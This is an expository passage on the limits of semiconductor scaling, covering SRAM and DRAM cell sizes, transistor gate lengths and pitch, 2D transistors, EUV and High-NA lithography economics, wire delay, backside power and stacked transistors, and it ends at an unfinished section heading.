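TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres at N5 in 2020. WikiChip Fuse reported that it shrank to 0.0199 in the first version of N3 and returned to 0.021 in N3E. WikiChip Fuse also calculated the size of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The chip would cover 56 square millimetres at N5, with SRAM taking up 22.5% of the area, and 44 square millimetres at N3, with SRAM taking up nearly 30%. The logic would shrink by more than a quarter, but the whole chip would shrink by only about a fifth.

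For N2, Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* gave a cell size of about 0.0175 square micrometres, but *Memory*, TSMC's own research summary, gives 0.021 again. TSMC still made its SRAM blocks about 10% denser, at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, by reducing the circuitry around the cells. LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* explains that nanosheets leak less when off, for the same current when on, so twice as many cells can share a wire and its supporting circuits. Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, reached the same density with the previous generation of transistors, though at lower speed, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted by Design & Reuse (2025). Better layout cannot deliver such gains for much longer, because cells of 0.021 square micrometres already fill about four-fifths of the block, and removing everything else would raise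 the density by at most a quarter.

TSMC now expects a smaller SRAM cell in its A14 process, which it plans to put into production in 2028. Its paper for a December 2026 conference gives an area below 0.017 square micrometres, according to *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Dayo and colleagues therefore exaggerated when they wrote that chipmakers could no longer make SRAM cells smaller. But the cell would shrink only from 0.021 to 0.017 square micrometres in eight years. At that rate, density would double every 26 years.

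### DRAM: tall capacitors and patient transistors

DRAM cells are still getting smaller but no longer cheaper. Dayo and colleagues found that the cost per byte had been flat for more than a decade, and they saw no industry plan that would reduce it much within five years.

Part of the cost comes from the capacitor. It has to hold enough charge for the chip to distinguish a 1 from a 0, and its capacitance is proportional to its surface area. Manufacturers therefore build it as a tall, narrow cylinder. If they divide the cylinder's width by 1.4, they have to multiply its height by 1.4 to keep the same surface area, so the ratio of height to width doubles. Etching such deep, narrow holes is slow and expensive.

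The cell's transistor also has to leak far less than one in a processor. If the capacitor stores 10 femtocoulombs, about 62,000 electrons, and can lose a tenth of them before the chip refreshes it 64 milliseconds later, the leakage can be at most 16 femtoamperes. A logic transistor 20 nm wide that just meets the industry target of 0.1 nanoamperes per micrometre leaks about 130 times as much. DRAM makers therefore use longer, folded channels, which are harder to make than the short channels of logic chips.

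Memory makers are trying to turn the cell on its side or stand its transistor upright. The highlights of the VLSI Symposium (2026), a conference on chip technology, include a vertically stacked DRAM from Samsung and an SK Hynix cell with a vertical transistor. The SK Hynix cell takes up 4F², where F is half the distance from one wire to the next. The usual layout takes up 6F², so the new cell saves a third of the area without finer lines. Dayo and colleagues expect stacked DRAM to store more bits in the same area but note that nobody yet knows its cost.

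### How short can a gate be?

Published minimum gate lengths for silicon differ by more than a factor of 20, mainly because they are based on different criteria. The lowest reflect only how small a structure can exist, while the highest are the shortest lengths at which a transistor still meets the industry's targets for on current and leakage. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026), a review of atomically thin semiconductors, puts the practical limit for silicon near 10 nm.

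| Gate or channel length | Transistor | What the estimate assumes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nm | any silicon | the gate is as long as one repeating unit of the crystal | Epoch AI's survey |
| 1.2 nm | silicon | the barrier is as long as the channel | disputed in *Fundamental constraints* |
| 3 nm | silicon | the state of the art in 2010 | Epoch AI's survey |
| 6 nm | silicon, 2 nm thick | a device that Intel built | Xi and colleagues |
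| about 10 nm | silicon | practical limits on gate control | Trakarnvanich and colleagues |
| 12 nm | silicon, 4.5 nm thick | simulation; the on current meets the industry target | Xi and colleagues |
| 4 nm | molybdenum disulfide, 0.7 nm thick | simulation; same target | Xi and colleagues |

The figure of 1.2 nm is too low to be useful. By the tunnelling formula above, about 5% of the electrons would get through a barrier of that length, and *Fundamental constraints* argues that the real barrier would be shorter still.

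The estimate of 12 nm is better supported. An IBM research alliance had already built a nanosheet transistor with a gate about 12 nm long and a channel about 5 nm thick. Intel's 6 nm device shows that silicon can work at half that gate length. But its channel is only 2 nm thick, and at that thickness a difference of one atomic layer shifts the threshold voltage by about 15 mV, so making billions of matching transistors would be much harder than making one.

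Epoch AI used 0.7 nm as a hard limit in its forecast of GPU performance. The number comes from a prototype whose fin was a single layer of another material, 0.7 nm wide. Epoch AI applied the limit to the size in the process name, because in its data that size had shrunk along with the smallest real dimensions. That link is unlikely to hold, since imec's planned A2 (0.2 nm) generation still has a 10 nm gate.

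### The space between gates

Transistor density depends more on the gate pitch than on the gate length. Xi and colleagues add up the smallest dimensions they consider practical for a future silicon transistor: 10 nm for the gate, 5 nm for an insulating spacer on each side, and 16 nm for the metal contact, giving a pitch of 36 nm. If the gate could shrink to 4 nm and nothing else changed, the pitch would fall to 30 nm, and 1.2 times as many transistors would fit in a row.

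The contact can't shrink freely because its resistance rises as its area falls. All the current has to pass through a contact at each end of the channel, so high contact resistance slows the transistor even if the channel conducts well. In silicon transistors, manufacturers reduce this resistance by growing heavily doped material at the ends of the channel. Xi and colleagues expect this material to become difficult to grow in a space less than 16 nm wide.

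In Imec's 2026 roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the gate pitch stays almost constant. Most of the planned gain comes from reducing the cell height, which is the height of the rows in which designers place logic circuits. Multiplying the cell height by the gate pitch gives a rough measure of the area that logic needs.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Product |
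|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,300 nm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,200 nm² |
| A10 | 2030 to 2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,100 nm² |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,400 nm² |
| A5 | 2035 to 2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,700 nm² |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

From N2 to A3 the area falls by a factor of 3.2, with a factor of 1.2 from the smaller pitch and 2.6 from the lower cell height. Logic density therefore doubles about every seven and a half years over the 13-year period. This depends on stacking transistors from about A7 on.

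Intel's products already follow the same pattern. Their gate pitch stayed at 50 nm from Intel 4 through Intel 3 to 18A. From Intel 3 to 18A, the height of the densest cells fell from 210 nm to 160 nm, which accounts for the whole 1.3-fold gain in density that Intel advertises.

### Transistors a few atoms thick

Two-dimensional (2D) semiconductors are crystals that form sheets a few atoms thick. The most studied is molybdenum disulfide, in which a layer of molybdenum lies between two layers of sulphur. Another, tungsten diselenide, is suited to p-type transistors. The surfaces of these sheets are naturally smooth and have no unfinished chemical bonds, unlike those of equally thin silicon, so electrons still move well through them.

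Because the channel is so thin, the gate can be very short. The approximation for λ is proportional to the square root of the thickness, so going from 4.5 nm of silicon to 0.7 nm of molybdenum disulfide should reduce the minimum gate length from 12 nm to about 4.7 nm. The detailed quantum simulations by Xi and colleagues gave 4 nm.

Experiments support the basic idea. In August 2026, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Stanford showed that transistors with a channel one atomic layer thick can be made very small without performing worse, as Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026) reported. According to Trakarnvanich and colleagues, laboratories have also built whole processors from 2D transistors, ranging from a one-bit design in 2017 to recent ones that run the RISC-V instruction set, an open standard used in commercial chips.

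Two months before the Chalmers result, imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML made both n-type and p-type 2D transistors on 300 mm wafers with a gate pitch of 50 nm. *ASML, TSMC, and imec move 2D transistors closer to manufacturing reality* (Chen, 2026) called it the first demonstration at that scale with a process compatible with industrial production. The gates were 28 nm long, and 94% of the devices worked, according to Luke James (2026) in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*.

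This is a large step for factory-made 2D transistors, but silicon is still far ahead. TSMC's "3 nm" process has shorter gates and a tighter gate pitch of 45 nm. If each transistor had a 94% chance of working and failures were independent, only about one in 500 circuits of 100 transistors would work, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. Xi and colleagues expect 2D channels to outperform silicon only at gate lengths below about 20 nm, so at 28 nm they can at best match it.

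Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose a test for what they call "2D supremacy". 2D transistors with gates shorter than 10 nm would have to match or beat silicon FinFETs or nanosheets of the same gate length on at least three of five measures: on current at equal leakage, the voltage needed to cut leakage tenfold, drain-induced barrier lowering, contact resistance, and variation across a meaningful sample, such as 100 devices. No published result has passed. The best results below 10 nm come from single devices, so they don't measure variation.

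Contacts are the hardest problem. Manufacturers can't implant dopants in a sheet one layer thick without destroying it, so they have to put metal directly on it, and the junction resists the current. The lowest published contact resistance is 42 ohm-micrometres, or 6,000 ohms at each contact for a channel 7 nm wide. For each contact, Xi and colleagues allow 10 nm for the narrowest trench they think a factory can etch and fill with metal, plus 3 nm of exposed sheet on each side. That again makes 16 nm, so a 2D transistor needs the same 36 nm pitch as a silicon one.

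They also simulated a circuit of stacked 2D transistors for the A2 generation. With the best published contacts, their basic design ran at less than half the target speed. Its channel was so narrow that the gate and wiring around it accounted for about five-sixths of the capacitance the transistor had to charge. A version with a 25 nm wide channel and idealised contacts reached about 90% of the target speed, and met the target only when they set the contact resistance to zero.

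The sheets are also hard to manufacture. A factory has to grow them evenly across a 300 mm wafer or transfer them from another surface. The sheets stick only weakly to neighbouring layers and can peel off when the factory polishes the wafer. Their lack of unfinished bonds helps the electrons but gives the insulator little to attach to, so the insulator grows unevenly. A sheet can also collapse when the factory etches away the material around it to make room for the gate. Devices from imec's production line still perform worse than the best laboratory devices, partly because the factory can't use some of the laboratories' contact metals and methods.

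Xi and colleagues, who work on 2D channels, expect them to enter production, if at all, only after chipmakers have taken stacked silicon transistors as far as they can. Mujtaba reports in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* that Imec's roadmap puts 2D channels between 2043 and 2046.

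## The limits of printing smaller patterns

Even if a smaller transistor would work, a factory has to print its pattern on the wafer. A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, also called a reticle, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the resist, a light-sensitive film on the wafer.

Chipmakers print the finest layers using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML has to position each mirror to within a nanometre.

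### Wavelength and aperture

Light spreads out when it passes through a fine pattern, and this limits how fine the printed lines can be:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is the smallest printable half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next), and λ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the angle at which light strikes the mask. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical lower limit for k₁.

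The smallest pitch a lens can print depends on how it forms an image. Lines with a pitch p split the light into several beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. The lens has to collect at least two beams, because a single beam would light the resist evenly. At best, two neighbouring beams enter at opposite edges of the lens, where their sines differ by 2 × NA. So p can't be smaller than λ/(2 × NA), and the half-pitch can't be smaller than 0.25 × λ/NA. The factor multiplying λ/NA is called k₁. Factories need some margin above 0.25, and a k₁ of 0.3 is already ambitious.

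| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.3 | At k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, with water under the lens | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

TSMC has already reached the limit of a single standard EUV exposure. By Chen's figures, the tightest metal pitch of its N3E process is 23 nm, a half-pitch of 11.5 nm. Gates are much further apart, and standard EUV easily prints a gate pitch of 45 nm, which is a half-pitch of 22.5 nm. Resolution therefore limits the wiring first, while the gate pitch depends mostly on the space needed for contacts and spacers.

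For the same reason, a real chip would gain far less transistor density from High-NA than advertised unless its gates also moved closer together. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives resolutions of 13 nm for standard EUV and 8 nm for High-NA, and says that High-NA allows about 2.9 times the transistor density in a single exposure. Squaring the ratio of the two resolutions gives a slightly lower figure, 2.6.

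A larger numerical aperture (NA) also makes focusing harder. *Some Fundamental Considerations* gives the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp, as k₂ × λ/NA². If k₂ is 1, the depth of focus falls from 124 nm at an NA of 0.33 to 45 nm at 0.55. High-NA systems therefore need flatter wafers and thinner resist, which absorbs less light.

The wavelength would allow finer lines than either machine can print. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (Giannopoulos and Mochi, 2024) describes lines with a half-pitch of 5 nm, made by crossing two beams of ordinary 13.5 nm light on the resist. The theoretical minimum for this method is a quarter of the wavelength, or 3.4 nm. But crossed beams produce only regular stripes, so the method is useful for testing resists but not for printing circuits.

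### Printing one layer in several passes

Chipmakers can print lines closer together than R allows if they divide a layer's pattern among several masks. To make lines with a pitch of 20 nm by double patterning, the factory uses one mask to print every second line, at a pitch of 40 nm, and etches them. It then coats the wafer again and uses a second mask to print the remaining lines in the gaps. Each extra pass repeats the coating, exposure, developing and etching, which adds cost, time and more chances for defects.

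The second pass also has to line up with the first. Tom's Hardware quotes an alignment accuracy of 0.7 nm for ASML's newest machine. If the lines and gaps are meant to be 10 nm wide, an error of that size shrinks one gap to 9.3 nm and widens the next to 10.7 nm. The narrower gap raises the capacitance between its two wires by about 8%, which slows their signals. A larger error can connect two wires that should be separate, or make a contact miss its wire.

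Another method avoids part of this problem. The factory prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Two walls of film remain for each line, which doubles the number of lines without a second alignment. The walls are as wide as the film is thick. But the method makes only lines of uniform width, and the factory needs further masks to cut them to length, so circuit designers have less freedom.

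High-NA reduces the number of passes. Intel found that it could replace three exposures with one, according to Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*.

### Shot noise

Light arrives as separate photons, and an EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light. The same energy therefore delivers far fewer of them. A typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per square nanometre, and one EUV photon carries 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules:

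3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ ≈ 20 photons per square nanometre

At 193 nm, the same dose delivers about 290 photons. The photons land at random, so two identical features can receive different numbers of them. If a feature receives N photons on average, the typical deviation is √N, or 1/√N as a fraction of the average. This variation is called shot noise.

About 2,000 photons strike a contact hole 10 nm wide and 10 nm long, but only those that the resist absorbs have any effect. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, it absorbs about 400 per hole, with a standard deviation of 20, or 5%. About one hole in a billion absorbs nearly 30% less light than intended. If those holes stay closed, a chip with 100 billion contacts has about 100 closed ones, any of which can ruin a circuit.

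| Width of the hole | Photons absorbed at 30 mJ/cm² | Typical deviation | Dose that keeps the deviation at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | 1,600 | 2.5% | 7.5 mJ/cm² |
| 10 nm | 400 | 5% | 30 mJ/cm² |
| 7 nm | 200 | 7% | 60 mJ/cm² |
| 5 nm | 100 | 10% | 120 mJ/cm² |

Halving the width of a hole requires four times the dose to keep the relative noise the same. A higher dose takes longer to deliver. At 135 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 27 seconds. If half of that time is exposure, doubling the dose adds 13 seconds and cuts the output to 90 wafers an hour. A brighter light source makes up for this slowdown, and Malik mentions a 1,000-watt source that ASML presented in 2025.

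More light doesn't remove all the randomness. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) points out that the resist's molecules are also randomly arranged, so one small area may contain more of the light-sensitive component than the next. Resist makers have long found that improving resolution, the smoothness of line edges or sensitivity to light usually worsens one of the other two. The paper studies polymers whose building blocks follow a fixed sequence, which would make the film more uniform. Better resists of this kind could lower the doses in the table, but they would not change how the noise grows as features shrink.

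### Why a die can't outgrow the mask

The standard mask is six inches square, with a usable pattern area of 104 by 132 mm. The lithography machine shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its length and width, so a single exposure can cover at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. This maximum area is called the reticle limit.

High-NA machines can expose only half the area that standard EUV machines can, because EUV masks work by reflection. Light strikes the mask about 6° from the vertical and leaves at 6° on the other side, and the incoming and outgoing cones of light must not overlap. Because the optics shrink the pattern fourfold, the numerical aperture (NA) at the mask is a quarter of that at the wafer. In a standard EUV machine, each cone therefore extends 4.7° on each side of its centre, so the two stay separate. At an NA of 0.55, they would extend 7.9° and overlap. Tilting the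 light further would separate them, but it would also cast longer shadows on the mask and weaken the reflection.

ASML instead reduces the image eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. In the eightfold direction, the cones spread by only 3.9°. But the 132 mm side of the pattern now prints as 16.5 mm rather than 33 mm, so the field shrinks to 429 square millimetres.

The largest dies already nearly fill the standard field, so their transistor counts can now grow only as fast as density. A die confined to the High-NA field would need twice the density to match the transistor count of a full-field die, which would take about eight years at TSMC's current pace. Companies can get around the limit by joining several dies in one package.

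Designers can also keep large dies and use High-NA for some of their layers. According to ASML (2026), Intel offers two ways to do this with existing masks: arranging the circuit to fit the smaller field, or exposing two halves and stitching them together. The halves must meet precisely, so stitching brings back some of the alignment problems that High-NA was meant to avoid.

A mask twice as long would restore the full field. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC started an industry project to introduce one. They plan to have a pilot line by 2031 and machines ready for production by 2033. Until then, High-NA users will have to work with half a field. ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, told Reuters that larger masks should also raise the machines' productivity by 40%, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026).

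### High-NA machines in production

Intel installed the first commercial High-NA machine in 2024 and is now the first company to sell large numbers of logic chips made with one. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using High-NA for certain layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors. These chips use Intel's 18A process, which doesn't need High-NA. Intel has approved machines with and without High-NA for these layers and reports matching yields. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, explains Intel's use of High-NA on 18A as practice for the next process, 14A, in which it will matter more.

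By September 2026, ten machines were running at four customers, and ASML was shipping or installing three more. In July, the machines were available for use 84% of the time (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). ASML's target is 90% for the last quarter of the year and 93% in the longer term.

Tom's Hardware and Malik both say the current model, the EXE:5200B, processes 175 wafers an hour, but ASML's head of High-NA products reported 135 in acceptance tests. The lower figure is the more credible measure of present performance. ASML expects later models to reach 180 by the end of the decade, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026).

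| Company | Product | High-NA in volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | some layers of 18A processors | 2026 |
| Intel | 14A processors | 2028 |
| Samsung | DRAM | by 2028 |
| SK Hynix | DRAM | 2028 |
| Samsung | "1 nm" logic | about 2030 |
| TSMC | process not yet named | from 2030 |

A machine costs about $380 million, two to three times as much as a standard EUV machine. A factory that wrote it off over five years and ran it whenever it was available would make about five million whole-wafer exposures at 135 wafers an hour and 84% availability, at $76 each. At 180 wafers an hour and 93% availability, the cost would fall to $52. These figures exclude electricity, masks, resist and maintenance, but they show how much the cost of an exposure depends on ASML meeting its productivity targets.

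### Is the limit physical or economic?

In April 2026, TSMC presented its processes up to 2029, none of which uses High-NA. *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said the company would adopt the technology when it brought "meaningful, measurable benefit". Five months later, TSMC committed to using High-NA from 2030. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (Van Gerven, 2026) calls this a major shift, but it is compatible with the April plan, which gave no date for adopting High-NA.

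Its reasons for waiting are economic. Intel's 18A chips are good evidence of this, because both kinds of machine print the same layers with matching yields, so a manufacturer can choose the cheaper one. Cutress relays an estimate, based on IBM's work, that one High-NA exposure costs two and a half times as much as a standard one. If only exposures are counted, High-NA is more expensive than double patterning (2.5 against 2) but cheaper than triple patterning (2.5 against 3).

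Each pass also needs its own etching and cleaning. If those steps cost more than half as much as a standard exposure, High-NA would already be cheaper than double patterning. But Cutress cites modelling by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which found that double patterning was still cheaper and that High-NA would start to pay off for most layers around 2030. TSMC's date fits that estimate.

A chipmaker short of EUV machines may decide differently, because a High-NA machine that replaces three exposures frees standard machines for other wafers. Intel says using High-NA on 18A has increased output. Intel's and TSMC's statements also serve their own interests. Intel bought early and wants customers for 14A, while TSMC has many standard machines and would like to keep using them for as long as possible.

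Still, physics determines much of the cost. The half field comes from the geometry of reflected light, and the slow exposures come from shot noise. Chipmakers can pay for stitching, brighter sources and extra passes to get around these problems. Printing would reach a stricter physical limit if no affordable dose kept random defects rare enough for large chips to work. Shot noise could in principle cause this, but current production has not reached that point.

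### Larger apertures, shorter wavelengths and nanoimprint

ASML has proposed Hyper-NA machines, with an NA above 0.75, as the next step after High-NA. Malik reports that ASML expects to need them in the second half of the 2030s. An NA of 0.75 would give a half-pitch of 5.4 nm at a k₁ of 0.3, but a depth of focus of only about 24 nm.

A shorter wavelength would also print finer lines, but it makes shot noise worse. Light of half the wavelength has photons with twice the energy, so the same dose delivers half as many. If the features also shrink to half their width, each receives an eighth as many photons. Resists generally become less sensitive as well, with the required dose rising in inverse proportion to the wavelength, according to *Evaluation of X-ray/EUV Nanolithography Facility at AS Through Wavefront Propagation Simulations* (2023). Doubling the dose would raise the photons per feature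 to a quarter of the original number, but would slow exposure. Work on shorter wavelengths is still at the research stage.

*Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) proposes a cheaper machine with a smaller aperture and only two projection mirrors instead of the usual six. If each mirror reflects 70% of the light, leaving out four lets through about four times as much. The extra photons would reduce the noise, and multiple patterning would have to make up for the coarser image. Nobody has yet built such a machine for production.

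Nanoimprint presses a template into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. It doesn't project an image, so diffraction doesn't limit the detail. But the template's features have to be as small as those of the finished pattern, whereas a projection mask's can be four times as large. The template also touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can damage both. Canon has offered a nanoimprint machine for chipmaking since 2023, with a stated line width of 14 nm. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have based their plans for leading logic chips on EUV.

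## Wires, heat and circuits built in layers

A transistor usually switches faster when it gets smaller, but a thinner wire carries signals more slowly. Wiring therefore cancels a growing part of the gain from smaller transistors. Chipmakers can move some of the wires to the back of the chip, or build circuits in layers so that signals have less far to travel. But each added layer makes the chip harder to cool.

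### Why thinner wires are slower

The resistance of a wire is

R = ρ × L / A

where L is its length, A its cross-section and ρ the resistivity of the metal. If the width and height of a wire both shrink by a factor of 1.4, the cross-section halves and each micrometre has twice the resistance.

In very narrow wires, the resistivity rises as well. At room temperature, an electron in copper travels about 39 nm on average before it collides with something, usually a vibrating atom. In a wire 20 nm wide, it often hits a wall or a boundary between two grains of the metal first. Suppose that the electron has one such collision for every wire width w it travels, and that each collision sends it off in a random direction. Then

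ρ = ρ₀ × (1 + 39 nm / w)

where ρ₀ is the resistivity of a thick piece of copper, 17 nanoohm-metres. This is a rough estimate, because the true value depends on how smooth the walls are and how large the grains.

A wire also has capacitance, about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre. This hardly changes with width as long as the gaps between wires shrink too. A signal has to charge this capacitance through the wire's own resistance, which takes a time of about R × C / 2. For square copper wires, the formulas give:

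| Width | Resistivity compared with thick copper | Resistance per micrometre | Delay over 100 micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 1.4 times | 2.4 ohms | 2.4 picoseconds |
| 40 nm | 2 times | 21 ohms | 21 picoseconds |
| 20 nm | 3 times | 125 ohms | 125 picoseconds |
| 10 nm | 4.9 times | 830 ohms | 830 picoseconds |

From the first row to the last, the wire's cross-section falls 100-fold and its delay rises 350-fold. At 3 GHz a clock cycle lasts 333 picoseconds, so a signal in the thinnest wire would take two and a half cycles to travel a tenth of a millimetre.

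A wire's resistance and capacitance are both proportional to its length, so its delay grows with the square of the length. A wire that becomes shorter and thinner along with its circuit has at best the same delay as before, while the transistors around it get faster. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), Tingbo He, who runs the semiconductor business of the Chinese company Huawei, puts the delay from a transistor's local wiring at several times that of the transistor itself.

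Copper atoms also drift into the insulator, so factories line each trench with a barrier layer about 2 nm thick. In a trench 10 nm wide and 10 nm deep, that leaves room for only 6 by 8 nm of copper, and the resistance roughly triples. In bulk, ruthenium has more than four times the resistivity of copper, but its electrons travel only about 7 nm between collisions and it can do without the barrier. By the same estimate, a ruthenium wire in the same trench would have about half the resistance of the lined copper wire.

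Designers route long connections through the upper levels of metal, where the wires are much wider. They also insert repeaters, small amplifiers that split a long wire into short stretches, so that the delay grows only in proportion to the wire's total length. Repeaters take up space and use power.

### The energy of moving a bit

The formula for switching power, P = αCV²f, doesn't contain resistance. A thin wire takes longer to charge than a thick one, but it needs the same energy if its capacitance is the same. Longer wires need more energy because they have more capacitance. A wire one millimetre long has a capacitance of about 200 femtofarads, so charging and discharging it at 0.7 volts takes 0.1 picojoules. The gate of a small transistor has a capacitance of roughly 0.1 femtofarads, so the same energy could switch about 2,000 gates.

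In the processing blocks of a modern phone chip, the wires routinely use more energy than the logic gates. A second paper by Tingbo He, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), compares this to an office worker who spends more energy on the commute than at the desk. Shortening the wires saves energy in proportion to the length removed, and in wires without repeaters, the delay falls with the square of the length.

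### Power from the back of the chip

Power wires take up space that could hold signal wires. In most chips, current enters at the top of the wiring and passes down through every level of metal to the transistors. An accelerator that uses 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts draws about 1,400 amperes. If the path has a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm, the voltage drops by 0.07 volts, a tenth of the supply. The designer then has to raise the supply voltage or accept slower transistors.

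Backside power delivery moves the power wires under the transistors. After building the transistors and the signal wiring, the factory bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, grinds away most of the silicon from the back and builds thick power wires there. The current takes a shorter path through wider metal, and the signal wires on the front have more room.

Chipmakers can use that room to pack the logic more tightly or to space the wires further apart. TSMC uses it to make A16 denser, while Intel chose wider spacing for 18A. 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a summary of a chip teardown, explains that Intel relaxed its tightest wire pitch to 36 nm to simplify the process and raise yield. Wider pitches also need fewer lithography passes, which offsets some of the extra work on the back.

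Backside power makes cooling harder. Silicon conducts heat well and spreads it sideways from hot spots, but the factory grinds most of the silicon away. The transistors then lie between two stacks of wiring and insulator, which conduct heat much less well.

### Transistors on top of transistors

The smallest-scale way to build circuits in layers is to stack individual transistors. In today's CMOS circuits, the n-type and p-type transistors sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. Xi and colleagues note that this can double transistor density without shrinking any horizontal feature.

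In practice the gain will be smaller, because the lower transistor's contacts have to get past the upper one and the cell still needs room for its wires. In imec's roadmap, stacking starts with the A7 generation, but the area that logic needs falls by only 18% from A10 to A7.

A factory can build the two transistors of a CFET together or one after the other. Building them together takes fewer steps, but the gates are hard to make. The two transistors need different gate metals, and with gates 10 nm long, the vertical gap between channels is only 5 to 7 nm. The insulator and the first metal can fill that gap before the factory gets to the second transistor. Building them in sequence avoids this problem, but silicon gates usually need heating above 800 °C, which would destroy finished wiring. Xi and colleagues therefore describe a sequence for silicon in which the factory flips the wafer twice,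 so that it finishes all the hot steps before adding metal. Each transistor then needs its own lithography steps, which add cost and alignment errors.

IBM (2026) presented its version, NanoStack, in June. It joins two wafers with a very thin insulating layer and staggers the upper transistors relative to the lower ones. IBM calls the process "0.7 nm" or "7 angstrom", though IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* says the figure isn't the width of the metal wires.

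| NanoStack | Built or measured | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | two bonded layers, with separately optimised channels for n-type and p-type transistors | at least a decade of further scaling |
| Circuits | a working inverter, which switched as expected | accelerators with 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times today's |
| Speed and energy | no processor results | 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency than IBM's 2021 "2 nm" chip |
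| Production | research line in Albany, New York | in five years at the earliest |

IBM also announced a research result with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of its research chip from five years earlier, in 2021. The density figure measures how tightly the structures fit. It is not evidence that a chip with 100 billion transistors works, because the circuit IBM describes testing is an inverter, which needs only two.

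The sixfold gain for accelerators is the least certain figure. Twice as many transistors at 1.5 times the speed would give a factor of three over IBM's "2 nm" chip. The remaining factor of two presumably comes from comparing with today's accelerators, which use older processes. For SRAM, IBM reports a gain of 40%. This would be a large step for a type of memory that has almost stopped shrinking, but it too would first have to work in mass production.

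### Layers of silicon ten nanometres thick

A factory can also build a whole layer of circuits, cover it, and build another on top, instead of stacking the two transistors of a pair. Temperature is the main difficulty here too. Making good silicon crystals and transistors takes about 1,000 °C, while the wiring in the finished layer tolerates only about 400 °C. Researchers have tried other materials for the upper layers, such as metal oxides and carbon nanotubes, but these make worse transistors than crystalline silicon.

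Qing Cao's group at the University of Illinois found a way to keep using silicon by doing the high-temperature steps in advance. *A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026) describes how the researchers dope a separate wafer and peel off a membrane at most 10 nm thick. A roller presses the membrane onto the finished circuits at no more than 200 °C. The transistors need no further high-temperature steps because they are "junctionless", with the same heavy doping in source, channel and drain. The membrane is thin enough for the gate to push the electrons out of the channel and switch the transistor off.

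The group built three layers of 625 transistors each. Between 98% and 100% of the transistors worked. They carried about as much current as standard silicon transistors, and at least three to four times as much as stacked devices made of other materials. The researchers connected the layers into logic circuits and a memory cell whose six transistors were spread over three layers. *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that these circuits took up as little as a third of the area of flat ones.

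Stacking more than three layers and producing the chips in a commercial factory are still projections. If 98% of transistors work, about 11% of six-transistor memory cells fail, and a processor can tolerate only a tiny fraction of that failure rate. *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) reports that the circuits also need higher voltages than normal. Energy use rises with the square of the voltage, so this could cancel the energy saved by shorter wires.

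Heavy doping may cause trouble later because the number of dopant atoms varies from one transistor to the next. At 10¹⁹ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, a plausible value for a junctionless transistor, a channel measuring 10 by 20 by 5 nm contains ten dopants on average, with a typical deviation of three. Chipmakers stopped doping the channels of their smallest transistors to avoid this variation.

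### Bonding finished wafers

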